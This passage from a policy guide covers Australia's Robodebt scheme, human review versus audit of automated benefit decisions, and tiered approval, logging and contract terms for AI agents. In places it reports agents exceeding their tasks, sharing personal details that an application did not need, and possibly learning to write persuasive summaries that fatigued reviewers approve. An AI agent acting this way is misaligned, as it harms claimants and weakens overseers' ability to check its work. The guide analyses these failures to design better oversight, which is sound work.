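| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot of 2,600 don't respond | Staff draft a briefing for the DHS secretary but do not send it |
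| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raises concerns with managers and then the secretary | The secretary does not engage with them |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service writes to the minister; reports of wrong debts fill the media | The government changes parts of the process and defends averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaged income can't prove a debt | DHS doesn't appeal, and keeps averaging |
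| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises DSS, in draft, that averaging is not permissible | DSS leaves the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches much the same conclusion | The government announces the end of debts based only on averaging eight weeks later |

The 2014 comparison was enough to show that the method needed other evidence, although it doesn't show how large the differences were or whether the averaged debts were always too high. The detection delay was four years and four months, from the start of large-scale averaging in July 2015 to the announcement in November 2019, and hardly any of that time was spent looking for the fault.

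The public argument about accuracy centred on figures that did not measure errors in the debts. DHS said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. Those letters had caused recipients some trouble but had not left them with a debt. The 80 per cent included all the averaged debts, which DHS had raised without knowing what people earned each fortnight. Finding the error rate would have required recalculating a random sample of those debts from pay records, much as DHS had done before launch.

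### Why nobody stopped it

In early 2017, the minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the software calculated an averaged debt. The step resembled in-process review but left averaging in place, so staff who followed the procedure would still raise a debt with no legal basis.

Outside scrutiny failed for a similar reason. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the system's business rules in 2017 and concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had. DSS first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then supplied the advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman decided not to question the legality of averaging in the report, which ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was lawful. The royal commission found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman, so the investigation had relied on an unreliable record.

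The tribunal could overturn individual debts but could not stop the software from raising more. DHS complied by recalculating those debts with other evidence but otherwise ignored the rulings. Decisions at the tribunal's first level were not public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out that an appeal to the second level would have made them public. By not appealing, DHS kept other claimants and tribunal members from learning how weak its case was.

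The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 decision that such debts could not be legally enforced. The commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions together or bringing important ones to senior officials. It blamed a culture in which staff did not want to deliver bad news, and found that several senior officials had concealed it, problems that better logs alone would not have solved.

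DHS was slow to learn even from deaths. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a death may have prompted a review of that case, but never of the scheme as a whole.

### What it cost

The government closed the scheme altogether in June 2020. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but DHS had not established by how much, or whether the sum was worth recovering.

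The scheme was supposed to save A$4.772 billion. The commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of about A$565 million.

The government settled the first class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. A further settlement was approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) calls it the largest class action settlement in the country's history and puts the total cost to the government after the class actions at more than A$2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government plans to exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and from the income test for benefits.

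### Making an audit count

An audit can fail because nobody reads the log. To prevent this, one named person should be responsible for reading it each week and responding to what it shows. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that both agencies set up systems to identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that DSS either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had decided not to. The Household Benefits Office could apply the same rule to audit findings, with a much shorter deadline, so that nobody can leave an unwelcome finding in draft.

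Auditors need the power to stop the system as well as access to its logs. Taylor understood the problem in 2016, but could only report it to people who wanted the scheme to continue. Under the ICO checklist, reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions. A firmer safeguard is to decide in advance what happens after an alarm. If 11 of the week's 50 cases are wrong, suspensions could pause automatically until the head of operations gives written reasons to restart them, so claimants would be protected if nobody acted.

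An outside auditor would help where the whole leadership is committed to a programme. The commission recommended that the Australian Government consider creating a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions across government. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but here that meant agreeing only to consider such a body. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, links the question of whether to create one to the government's work on a general legal framework, which the government has yet to complete.

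Even a prompt and powerful audit comes after the harm. By auditing 50 of its 400 cases a week, the Household Benefits Office would find and correct about five of the 40 wrong suspensions. If the errors had a common cause, the office could use the log to find the other 35, but if they were scattered errors like the cleaner's, those 35 people would have to appeal. The office could find every error by reading all 400 cases, which would take 100 hours a week. Caseworkers could read the same files in the same time before any payment stopped.

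## AI agents that choose their own steps

The Household Benefits Office's software takes every claim through the same steps, so the office knows in advance where to put a caseworker. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that receives a goal, plans its own steps to reach it, and carries them out with the tools it has, such as a database, an email account or a payment system. An agent told to resolve the earnings discrepancies on the office's flagged claims might ask one claimant for payslips, write to another's employer, and correct someone else's record without contacting anybody.

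An official can map the steps an agent took on a claim only afterwards, so before launch there is no process chain in which to place a decision node. But the official can list the actions the agent's tools allow: reading a file, sending a letter, changing a record and stopping a payment. The official can then assign review by type of action, wherever that action comes in the agent's plan.

Staff can't approve every action the agent takes. If it takes 30 actions on each of the week's 400 flagged claims, that makes 12,000 actions. Approving them at a minute each would take 200 hours, twice what the office now spends reading files, and nearly all of the requests would be harmless.

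### The cleaner's claim in three tiers

The office could sort actions by how much harm they could do and how hard they are to undo. The agent carries out easily reversible actions on its own and logs them. A caseworker countersigns actions with a moderate effect. A named caseworker must approve any action that could do serious or lasting harm and record the reasons. For the cleaner's claim, this might work as follows.

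| The agent's action | Tier | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads her claim and the payroll record | Run and log | Nothing at the time; log reviewers may read the case later |
| Drafts a letter asking for payslips | Run and log | As above |
| Sends the letter | Countersign | Checks the wording and the address |
| Asks the employer whether she works there | Countersign | Checks that the message reveals no more about her than it must |
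| Removes the other woman's wages from her claim | Countersign | Compares the names and the payslips |
| Suspends her payment | Named approval | Reads the file, decides, and names the document that settled it |
| Registers a debt | Named approval | Confirms what she earned in each past week |

If the agent notices that the payroll record has another woman's name on it, the claim ends at the fifth row and the cleaner keeps her money. If it misses this and proposes a suspension, a caseworker still reads the cleaner's payslips before the suspension can take effect. Consequential steps therefore still get review inside the process, while the agent's reading and drafting are reviewed only through the logs.

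Suppose each claim needs three countersignatures at two minutes each, and every claim reaches a proposed suspension. The office would then spend 140 hours a week, 40 on countersignatures and 100 on suspensions, which is 40 more than it spends on reviews now. Any time saved has to come from letters and enquiries that caseworkers no longer handle.

The hard part is deciding which actions count as reversible. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose a tiered design for banks, which they have not tested in production. In their example, an agent suspects that someone is impersonating a client to request a transfer of €184,000 and recommends holding the payment. The design treats the hold as reversible and assigns it to the middle tier. This is reasonable for a suspicious transfer, but holding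 a benefit payment harms a claimant who lives on it. A benefits office should therefore sort actions by their effect on the claimant, not by how easily staff can reverse them in the database.

The company Dayos sorts its own IT requests into three tiers, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. A benefits office should automate less, because a claimant can't see a wrong entry in her file, whereas an employee whose password reset fails will complain within minutes.

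No list of actions will be complete, so the office also needs a default. IMDA recommends blocking any action that has no approval policy and, when supervisors are unreachable, any action that needs their approval. It also prefers limits built into the systems to instructions in the agent's prompt. If the payment system can't suspend anyone without a caseworker's approval, the safeguard doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions.

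### Small steps that add up

Even a well-enforced limit can fail if it applies to each action separately. Suppose the office relaxes its scheme and lets the agent cut a payment by up to £10 a week without approval. On one claim, the agent works through six payslips and makes a £9 cut for each, so the claimant now receives £54 a week less. A single cut of £54 would have gone to a caseworker, but nobody has looked at this claim because each cut was within the limit.

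This can happen without any fault in the agent, since working through payslips one at a time is a natural way to do the job. The office can prevent it by applying the limit to the running total for each claimant, so that the second £9 cut would have needed approval. It also needs a limit across claims, because a mistaken £9 cut on 400 claims takes £3,600 a week from people who can't spare it. IMDA describes a payroll agent with such a limit at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director declares the most the agent may pay out in total, and the system blocks anything beyond the authorised limits.

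A small action can also set off a larger one in another system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with an agent that is supposed only to draft replies to clients. Certain replies automatically mark a request as resolved, so the agent starts to close cases that staff haven't finished. Similarly, opening an HMRC enquiry immediately stopped the payment. The office should test what each tool triggers in other systems before assigning it to a tier.

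Agents may also do more than anyone asked while staying within their permissions, as software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One remedy is to have a person approve the whole plan before the agent starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this approach in some existing products. A caseworker who sees a plan to cut one woman's payment by £54 is more likely to object than one who sees six separate requests to cut it by £9. The system then has to stop the agent if it departs from the approved plan.

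### What governments advise

Canada's guide has the firmest rule. Whenever an agent's action changes a system's state, by sending, approving, spending or updating something, the design should include a human review or confirmation step, unless the action has a demonstrably low impact and is trivial to reverse. Departments should also plan how many staff the reviews will need and how to deal with fatigue. They should reassess the risks if the agent's tools, data, permissions or legal framework change, and these changes would also be good triggers for re-approval. Approval before deployment covers an agent's tools and their limits, because there is no fixed sequence of steps to approve.

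Australia gives agencies more choice. On 4 June 2026, its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published an addendum on agents to the government's AI technical standard. DTA (2026) says the addendum should let authorised staff monitor, adjust, pause or stop these systems. *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of the addendum, requires agencies to keep a human either in the loop or on the loop. It also suggests giving people a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, but an agency could meet the main requirement by having someone watch an agent that acts by default. If the agent suspended benefits, a payment would stop unless the person watching noticed in time.

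Singapore's framework is voluntary and more specific about approval. IMDA advises human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for behaviour that is unusual for the agent. It says approval requests should be short and state the risk. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require reviewers to write a justification before either approving or rejecting. This avoids the problem with the UK Home Office's immigration tool, where only rejecting took extra work. IMDA also suggests tracking override rates and response times, though an organisation would still need planted test cases to interpret them.

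The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, has written the *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) for state and local agencies. It is aimed at people who build agents for non-experts, such as a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. Its four principles are a clear purpose with measures of success; oversight and ownership; minimising known risks; and an accessible audit trail. Cressman accepts that small teams can't meet every goal, and asks them to document what they have left out and why. An approver could use that record to decide what to examine first.

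The OECD's Working Group on Agentic AI in Government is at an earlier stage. In *Governing with agentic AI*, published on 25 September 2026, its members write that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe. They formed the group to work out what governing with agents should look like in practice. Many governments are already interested in agents. Ommundsen's *Where should governments start with agentic AI?* cites a survey in which 90 per cent of 350 public-sector organisations planned to explore or deploy them within two to three years.

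### Singapore's programmers go first

In the IMDA framework, Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) describes how it deployed coding agents. It gave its staff Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. These agents write and run software and don't decide anyone's benefits, but the same checks would apply to agents that do.

GovTech first tested the agents for common failures and security threats. It then limited them to its own employees, whom it could train, and to systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools. In the meantime, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved connections. The next phase was beginning when IMDA published the account in mid-2026. It extends the agents to programmers in other agencies and then to contractors.

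GovTech also found that constant approval requests were a burden. It now lets users run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where an agent can carry out some commands without asking. A benefits office could similarly give its agent copies of the claims to work on and require approval only when a result goes back into the live system.

In a separate trial closer to benefits work, Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that can operate a web browser, including one that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent entered personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it had as required. A similar mistake in the cleaner's case could send her medical history to an employer who only had to confirm a name, which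 is a good reason to require a countersignature even on messages that look routine.

### How often people approve

All these schemes rely on people reading the requests. The best evidence on whether they do comes from programmers, because coding agents ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for a single action. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. They evidently do object when asked about the work as a whole, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

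Anthropic also had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the automated alternative it was comparing with these testers, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Neither point explains the fall during a session. Part of the fall could have occurred because the testers who clicked fastest also saw the most requests, but fatigue or habit is the more likely reason. At the Household Benefits Office, each of four caseworkers would face about 300 countersignatures a week.

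Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to make them refuse actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do without asking. Compared with people using the other designs, they saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task but approved more of them. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

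Part of the problem is that approval requests often give the reviewer too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most products show the raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, an uninformative request contributed to the problem, and in 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. A caseworker would learn much more from "Stop £90 a week from Monday; her payslips arrived on Thursday and nobody has opened them" than from "Update record 4471?"

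In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An office should therefore check a sample of past approvals against the evidence before moving an action to a lower tier, even if caseworkers have always approved it.

### How overseeing agents erodes skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of agents gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Testing before launch can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might choose, so someone has to judge its work while it runs. But the agent produces plans and messages faster than anyone can follow, and the person starts approving them by habit. The agent also takes over the tasks that taught people how to judge the work. A caseworker who no longer compares payslips with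 payroll records will be slower to notice that a record belongs to someone else.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a supplier counts approvals as successes when it trains the next version, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that tired people approve quickly.

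The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect in casework is uncertain. The argument comes from a position paper that draws on studies of other tasks, such as essay writing and programming, and some of its evidence on agents is self-reported. One objection is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. An office could test whether its caseworkers adapt by comparing the share of planted errors they catch from one year to the next.

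Their remedies include several that the office has already adopted for other reasons, such as recording one's own view first, planting known errors and removing volume targets. They also propose:

- regular practice at the underlying work without the agent;
- rotation between tasks, and enforced breaks;
- training in the errors to expect and in noticing when one's own attention is fading;
- a rule that nobody oversees output that they benefit from approving;
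- monitoring whether reviewers spend less time, disagree less or stop asking for evidence.

They acknowledge that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. Planted errors, breaks, rotation and audits work even if the reviewer's judgement has already declined.

Practice would add the most staff time. Handling 20 of the 400 claims from start to finish each week, at 45 minutes each, would take caseworkers 15 hours. Canada's guide recommends a similar exercise for comparing an expert's results with the agent's, and the same 15 hours could serve both purposes.

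### Which approvals a machine can replace

Another response is to stop asking people to approve actions that software can control better. The simplest way is to remove the agent's permission to take them. If it can't delete records, nobody has to approve a deletion. Anthropic has gone further and made an automated check the default in its coding agent, where another model examines each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones.

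In Anthropic's experiment, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 that it missed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

But those commands were obviously dangerous. An instruction to stop a payment looks the same whether the wages belong to the claimant or to a stranger. A program could have caught the cleaner's case by comparing the names on the two records, but it may have no record that another claimant didn't reply because she was in hospital. The office could therefore let software check addresses, amounts and names, and have caseworkers review suspensions and debts. This would save many of the 40 hours spent on countersignatures. Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

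The automated check also needs its own test before deployment. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that when commercial agents offer an alternative to user approval, it is often another AI model, which users may have little or no control over. Where a fixed rule is enough, such as a limit on the total cut to a payment, an approver can examine it much more easily than a model. Agencies short of staff will be tempted to automate more than the evidence supports. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department.

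### Reading an agent's log

Since most of the agent's actions get only log review, the office has to choose carefully what its reviewers sample. Suppose 1 per cent of actions are wrong. A reviewer who checks 50 random actions has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding an error. But if each claim takes 30 actions and the errors are independent, the chance that a claim contains at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. A reviewer who reads 50 whole claims should therefore find about 13 with an error, and can see whether it mattered. Reading whole claims takes longer, but only a reviewer who does so can notice six small cuts that add up.

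The log should record every tool the agent used, what it changed and who approved it. Canada's guide says the agent must not be able to alter this record. DTA also suggests capturing the reasoning that many agents write out as they work. IMDA cautions that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did, so log reviewers shouldn't treat it as a complete record of how the agent reached its result.

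Reviewers can still use what the agent wrote to decide where to look, as long as they check it against the actions in the log. If the agent wrote that the cleaner's payslips confirmed a second job, the log should show that it opened the payslips, and the payslips should name a second employer.

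## Choosing between the designs, with numbers

Whether an office uses an agent or a fixed program, it has limited staff hours to divide between reading cases before any harm occurs and approving and auditing the system. The Household Benefits Office can compare its options by counting how many people each would wrongly leave without money. All the rates below are assumptions, and an agency should replace them with its own measurements.

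- The software raises 400 flags a week, and 40 of them are wrong.
- A payroll supplier then changes how it records earnings. The office still gets 400 flags a week, but 160 are now wrong.
- Caseworkers who review the flags catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones (earlier examples used 50) and mistakenly clear 5 per cent of the correct ones.
- The approvers found no fault before launch, so without caseworkers every flag leads to a suspension.

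### A normal week and a bad one

The totals depend on how soon somebody stops the cause, so the table has two rows for each design.

| People wrongly suspended | Normal week | Week after the data change | First six weeks after it | First thirteen weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review, cause never stopped | 16 | 64 | 384 | 832 |
| Review, cause stopped after two weeks | 16 | 64 | 192 | 304 |
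| Gate and log review, cause never stopped | 40 | 160 | 960 | 2,080 |
| Gate and log review, cause stopped after two weeks | 40 | 160 | 480 | 760 |

Review also lets some overpaid people keep their payments. In a normal week, caseworkers mistakenly clear 18 of the 360 correct flags. After the data change they clear 12, because there are fewer correct flags. With gate and log review, every flagged payment stops, so the office misses none of these overpayments.

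Review takes 100 hours of staff time a week. Approval and audit together take 24 hours, of which 12.5 go to reading 50 logged cases and 11.5 are the weekly average for a 600-hour approval repeated once a year. In a normal week, the office that uses review spends 76 more hours and misses 18 overpayments to spare 24 people a wrong suspension.

### Overrides as an alarm

Caseworkers' overrides can also warn the office that something has changed. After the data change, correct overrides rise from 24 to 96 a week. The office can't yet tell these from mistaken ones, but it can see the weekly total rise from 42 to 108. A normal week would hardly ever have more than 60 overrides by chance, so an alarm set at that level would go off in the first week after the change. Someone who counted daily might notice within a day or two.

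The override count also responds to smaller faults. If wrong flags double to 80, the override count rises to about 64, and the office has nearly a three in four chance of an alarm that week. The weekly sample of 50 logged cases gave the office about a two in five chance.

But this works only if caseworkers recognise the new mistake. Suppose the supplier's change also alters the payslips, so that the evidence agrees with the error. Caseworkers then clear the 120 new wrong flags no more often than they clear correct ones. Each week they clear 24 of the old wrong flags, 6 of the new ones and, by mistake, 12 correct flags. The total number of overrides is still 42, although wrong suspensions have risen from 16 to 130 a week. Michigan's investigators similarly failed to recognise errors caused by averaging wages. To find such a fault, someone has to look outside the file, as the American auditors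 do when they contact claimants and employers.

### Where the ranking changes

If both offices fix the cause of wrong flags equally quickly, the reviewing office always has fewer wrong suspensions, because its caseworkers can clear flags but can't add any. The auditing office has fewer if its auditors act on what they find and nobody in the reviewing office acts on the caseworkers' overrides.

Suppose the auditing office stops the cause of the errors after two weeks. By then it has wrongly suspended 320 people, and its wrongful suspensions fall back to 40 a week. The reviewing office continues at 64 a week. After ten weeks both offices have wrongly suspended 640 people, and from then on the auditing office has the lower total. With a catch rate of 60 per cent, the totals are equal after five times as long as the auditors take to detect the problem, so if they take six weeks, the totals are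 equal after 30.

The catch rate makes a large difference. If caseworkers catch only 30 per cent of wrong flags, the reviewing office wrongly suspends 112 people a week, and its total passes that of the two-week auditors after a little more than three weeks. If they catch 75 per cent or more, its total never passes the auditors', because it wrongly suspends no more than 40 people a week even with the fault still running.

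Good approvers can also change which design does better. If they find the four-weekly fault and have it repaired before launch, only ten wrong flags a week remain. Caseworkers reviewing the unrepaired system would have to catch more than 75 per cent of its wrong flags to leave fewer.

So far each wrong suspension has counted as one, whatever it costs. Let *p* again be the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *m* the share of correct flags that caseworkers clear by mistake. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong suspension, *M* the cost of a missed overpayment, and *h* the cost of reviewing one flag. For an office that already has approval and audit, adding review is worth the money when

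*p* × *c* × *W* > *h* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *M*

The left side is the harm that review prevents per flag, and the right side is what review costs in staff time and missed overpayments. Suppose a caseworker costs £30 an hour, which makes *h* £7.50, and a missed overpayment costs £200. Review is then worthwhile if a wrong suspension costs more than the amount in the table.

| Catch rate | 1% of flags wrong | 10% wrong (normal) | 40% wrong (after the data change) |
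| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | £5,800 | £550 | £113 |
| 60% | £2,900 | £275 | £56 |
| 90% | £1,930 | £183 | £38 |

The cost of a wrong suspension is the hardest of these numbers to estimate and the easiest to manipulate. HMRC's compensation over Child Benefit averaged about £63 for each person who received any. An office that used £63 would conclude that review isn't worthwhile in a normal week. A better estimate would be the amount a claimant on £90 a week would want in return for going ten weeks without it. Few people with rent due would accept £275, even though they would eventually get the £900 back. The office should also add the cost of the hours its staff spend on the complaint, the appeal and the back payment.

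If the office chooses £1,000, review is worthwhile only when at least about 3 per cent of flags are wrong. Even this calculation gives a pound lost by a claimant the same weight as a pound lost by the treasury, which seems to favour the treasury too much.

### "Untenable"

A lack of staff may lead an agency to choose a design before anyone does these calculations. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Will reported for FedScoop that Rojas blamed cutbacks, which had left the department without the necessary resources or contract support. Rojas said AI tools would have to do the work and then report back.

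The department lost 20,300 of its roughly 110,300 employees between mid-January and mid-June 2025, according to the inspector general's count in American Ag Network's *USDA Workforce Fell by More Than 20,000 Employees in 2025*. By that December its workforce was nearly 27 per cent smaller than in September 2024, according to Rural Messenger's *USDA staff cuts hit farmers hard* (2026), and a farmers' representative in Kansas said people were waiting longer for help with applications. In July the department told a court that it planned to hire nearly 16,000 people in 2026. But Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce* reports that the department's updated staffing plans expected most of its hiring initiatives only to offset departures.

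Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and a minimal role, and let them work without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks, and had a buffer zone between its network and the outside. He would also monitor the tools continuously and apply "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network.

These security measures are sensible, and they limit the damage an agent can do by restricting what it can reach. But they do little to ensure that its decision about a particular person is right, so an agent that could only suspend payments could still wrongly suspend the cleaner's.

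Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser on IT at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for humans in the loop at the same event. He compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where the adult is still responsible for the consequences. Phogat is right that an agency can't pass responsibility to its software, but that principle doesn't help a department with too few people staff the reviews.

If the Household Benefits Office lost 27 per cent of its review hours, caseworkers could still read 292 of the 400 flags. Even if the office suspended the other 108 payments unread, wrong suspensions would rise only from 16 to about 22 a week, compared with 40 if it gave up review. After a cut of that size, the office would do better to choose more carefully which files to read than to stop reading them.

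### Volume, deadlines and software that can't wait

Review time grows with the number of cases, while approval takes roughly as long for a small system as for a large one. With fewer than about 46 flags a week, reading every file would take the office less time over a year than a 600-hour annual approval. With 4,000 flags a week, review would take 1,000 hours a week, or 40 caseworkers. An office of that size should probably spend its first few hundred hours reducing the number of wrong flags.

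Some steps can't wait for a person to review them. If a thief is using a stolen password to redirect someone's benefit, the software has to block the change at once, and a caseworker should look at it within hours. Suspected overpayments are less urgent. The official should also ask who set the deadline. The Household Benefits Office chose day 15 itself and could change it, but if the law sets a time limit for deciding applications, the office has to find enough staff to meet it.

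The software may also be unable to hold a case for review. A program that goes from flag to suspension in one overnight run may have no status for "waiting for a person", so caseworkers can only reverse suspensions after they happen. Australia's system had a similar gap, because it cancelled a payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure. Before signing a contract, the official could ask the supplier to leave a flagged test claim untouched for 30 days and show that the payments continue.

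### Savings targets, and who may move a check

Savings targets tend to favour designs without review. If the Household Benefits Office claims a saving of £90 a week for every payment it suspends, it will report £36,000 from a normal week's 400 flags, although it owes £3,600 of that to people it flagged wrongly. After the data change, it will still report £36,000, although it owes £14,400. With review, it would suspend 358 payments in a normal week and report £32,220, so managers would see the caseworkers as a loss. The office can avoid this by counting savings only after the appeal deadline and subtracting any money it has paid back.

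Governments often adopt AI expecting savings, without checking the results. OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 36 countries, reports that half base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings, but only 28 per cent have studied the impact of any AI use in government.

Officials who plan to replace caseworkers' review with approval and audit should first make sure that both exist. In the survey, only 14 of the 36 countries required a risk assessment before deployment and 11 conducted audits afterwards, so at most 11 had both. The figures cover 2023 and 2024 and leave out Germany and the United States, and many governments said they were preparing such measures.

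Someone may later change whatever design the agency chooses, as HMRC's workshop did when it moved the PAYE check. Twelve of the countries have internal committees that review AI use, but the OECD notes that the committees' impact depends on whether they can make or enforce decisions or only advise. The approval should therefore name the one person who may move or remove each check, and that person should not also be responsible for the savings target.

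### What the contract allows

If an agency buys its software, the contract may determine whether the agency can pause the system or read the logs. The OECD found that 21 of the 36 countries give agencies central support for buying AI. It warns that contracts may not adequately cover audits, monitoring or how to leave a supplier.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, has written a standard clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause lets the government suspend use of a language model "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the performance problems. The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety.

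The supplier has seven days to report a material change that makes the model's outputs notably worse or more biased, or weakens its safety limits. That is slow for a benefits office. If a change quadruples the number of wrong flags and the notice arrives a week later, an office without reviewers will have wrongly suspended 160 people by then, instead of the usual 40.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contained some terms that would help more. It would have required suppliers to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new version, or 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old one. Suppliers would also have had to provide a means of human intervention and a summary of the system's intermediate steps and decision points. GSA has since rewritten much of the clause, so an official should check the final text for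 these terms and add any that are missing to the agency's own order.

Suppliers objected strongly to that draft. The June version narrowed its scope and protected source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency can usually accept that protection, as long as it gets the inputs, output and version number for every decision. Log reviewers can use these records and outside evidence to find most wrong decisions without seeing the code.

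The final clause caps the supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25 per cent of the affected order if an agency ends a contract because of the supplier's failure. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature, and that it overrides conflicting terms of service. The clause would not cover the Household Benefits Office's comparison of two earnings figures. GSA may still change the clause in the formal rulemaking that is to follow.

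The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are not binding, but agencies can copy them into contracts. The clauses require the supplier to provide automatic logs, a way to override or reverse an output, and a way to stop the system safely. The supplier must keep the logs under its control for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end. Real-time access to the logs is optional, so an office that wants to audit them weekly should include it.

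These clauses also require the supplier to reassess the system after substantially modifying it. They don't cover a payroll company changing how it records earnings or an agency deciding to move a check, because the supplier makes neither change. The agency's own re-approval triggers have to cover both.

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include an adaptable light version for systems that are not high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expected most AI purchases to fall under the light version, and criticised it for having no default terms on corrective action or audit. A buyer who doesn't know to ask for an audit would therefore not get one.

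Since neither set of clauses covers everything, the Household Benefits Office should ask for these terms itself:

- it may hold any case, or pause all suspensions, without the supplier's consent and without a charge;
- it receives the full record of every decision each week, in a format its staff can search;
- it gets 30 days' notice of any planned change to the rules, the model or the data format, with time to run old claims through the new version;
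- the supplier can restore the previous version within one working day;
- the contract fixes the price of changing a threshold or a routing rule.

The price matters because an office that has to negotiate every small change will put up with a bad threshold for longer.

### A decision procedure

An official can go through these steps for each consequential step on the process map.

1. Check the law. If it requires a person's judgement, a person must review every case before the step takes effect, whatever the calculation says.
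2. Consider the worst result of a mistake. If the agency can't undo it, as with an arrest or a deportation, it should also require review in every case.
3. Check that the software can hold a case and that the contract lets the agency pause the system and read the logs. If not, the agency should fix this before it automates the step.
4. Repair known faults before hiring reviewers.
5. Decide whether approval and audit are enough. They suffice if the law permits automation, the rule needs no judgement, a mistake does little harm and is quick to reverse, and tests have found few errors. Someone must also read the logs every week and have the power to stop the system. Sending reminders or applying an annual increase in benefit rates would usually qualify.
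6. In all other cases, start with full review. Most suspensions and debts belong here, because the agency doesn't yet know its error rate or its catch rate.
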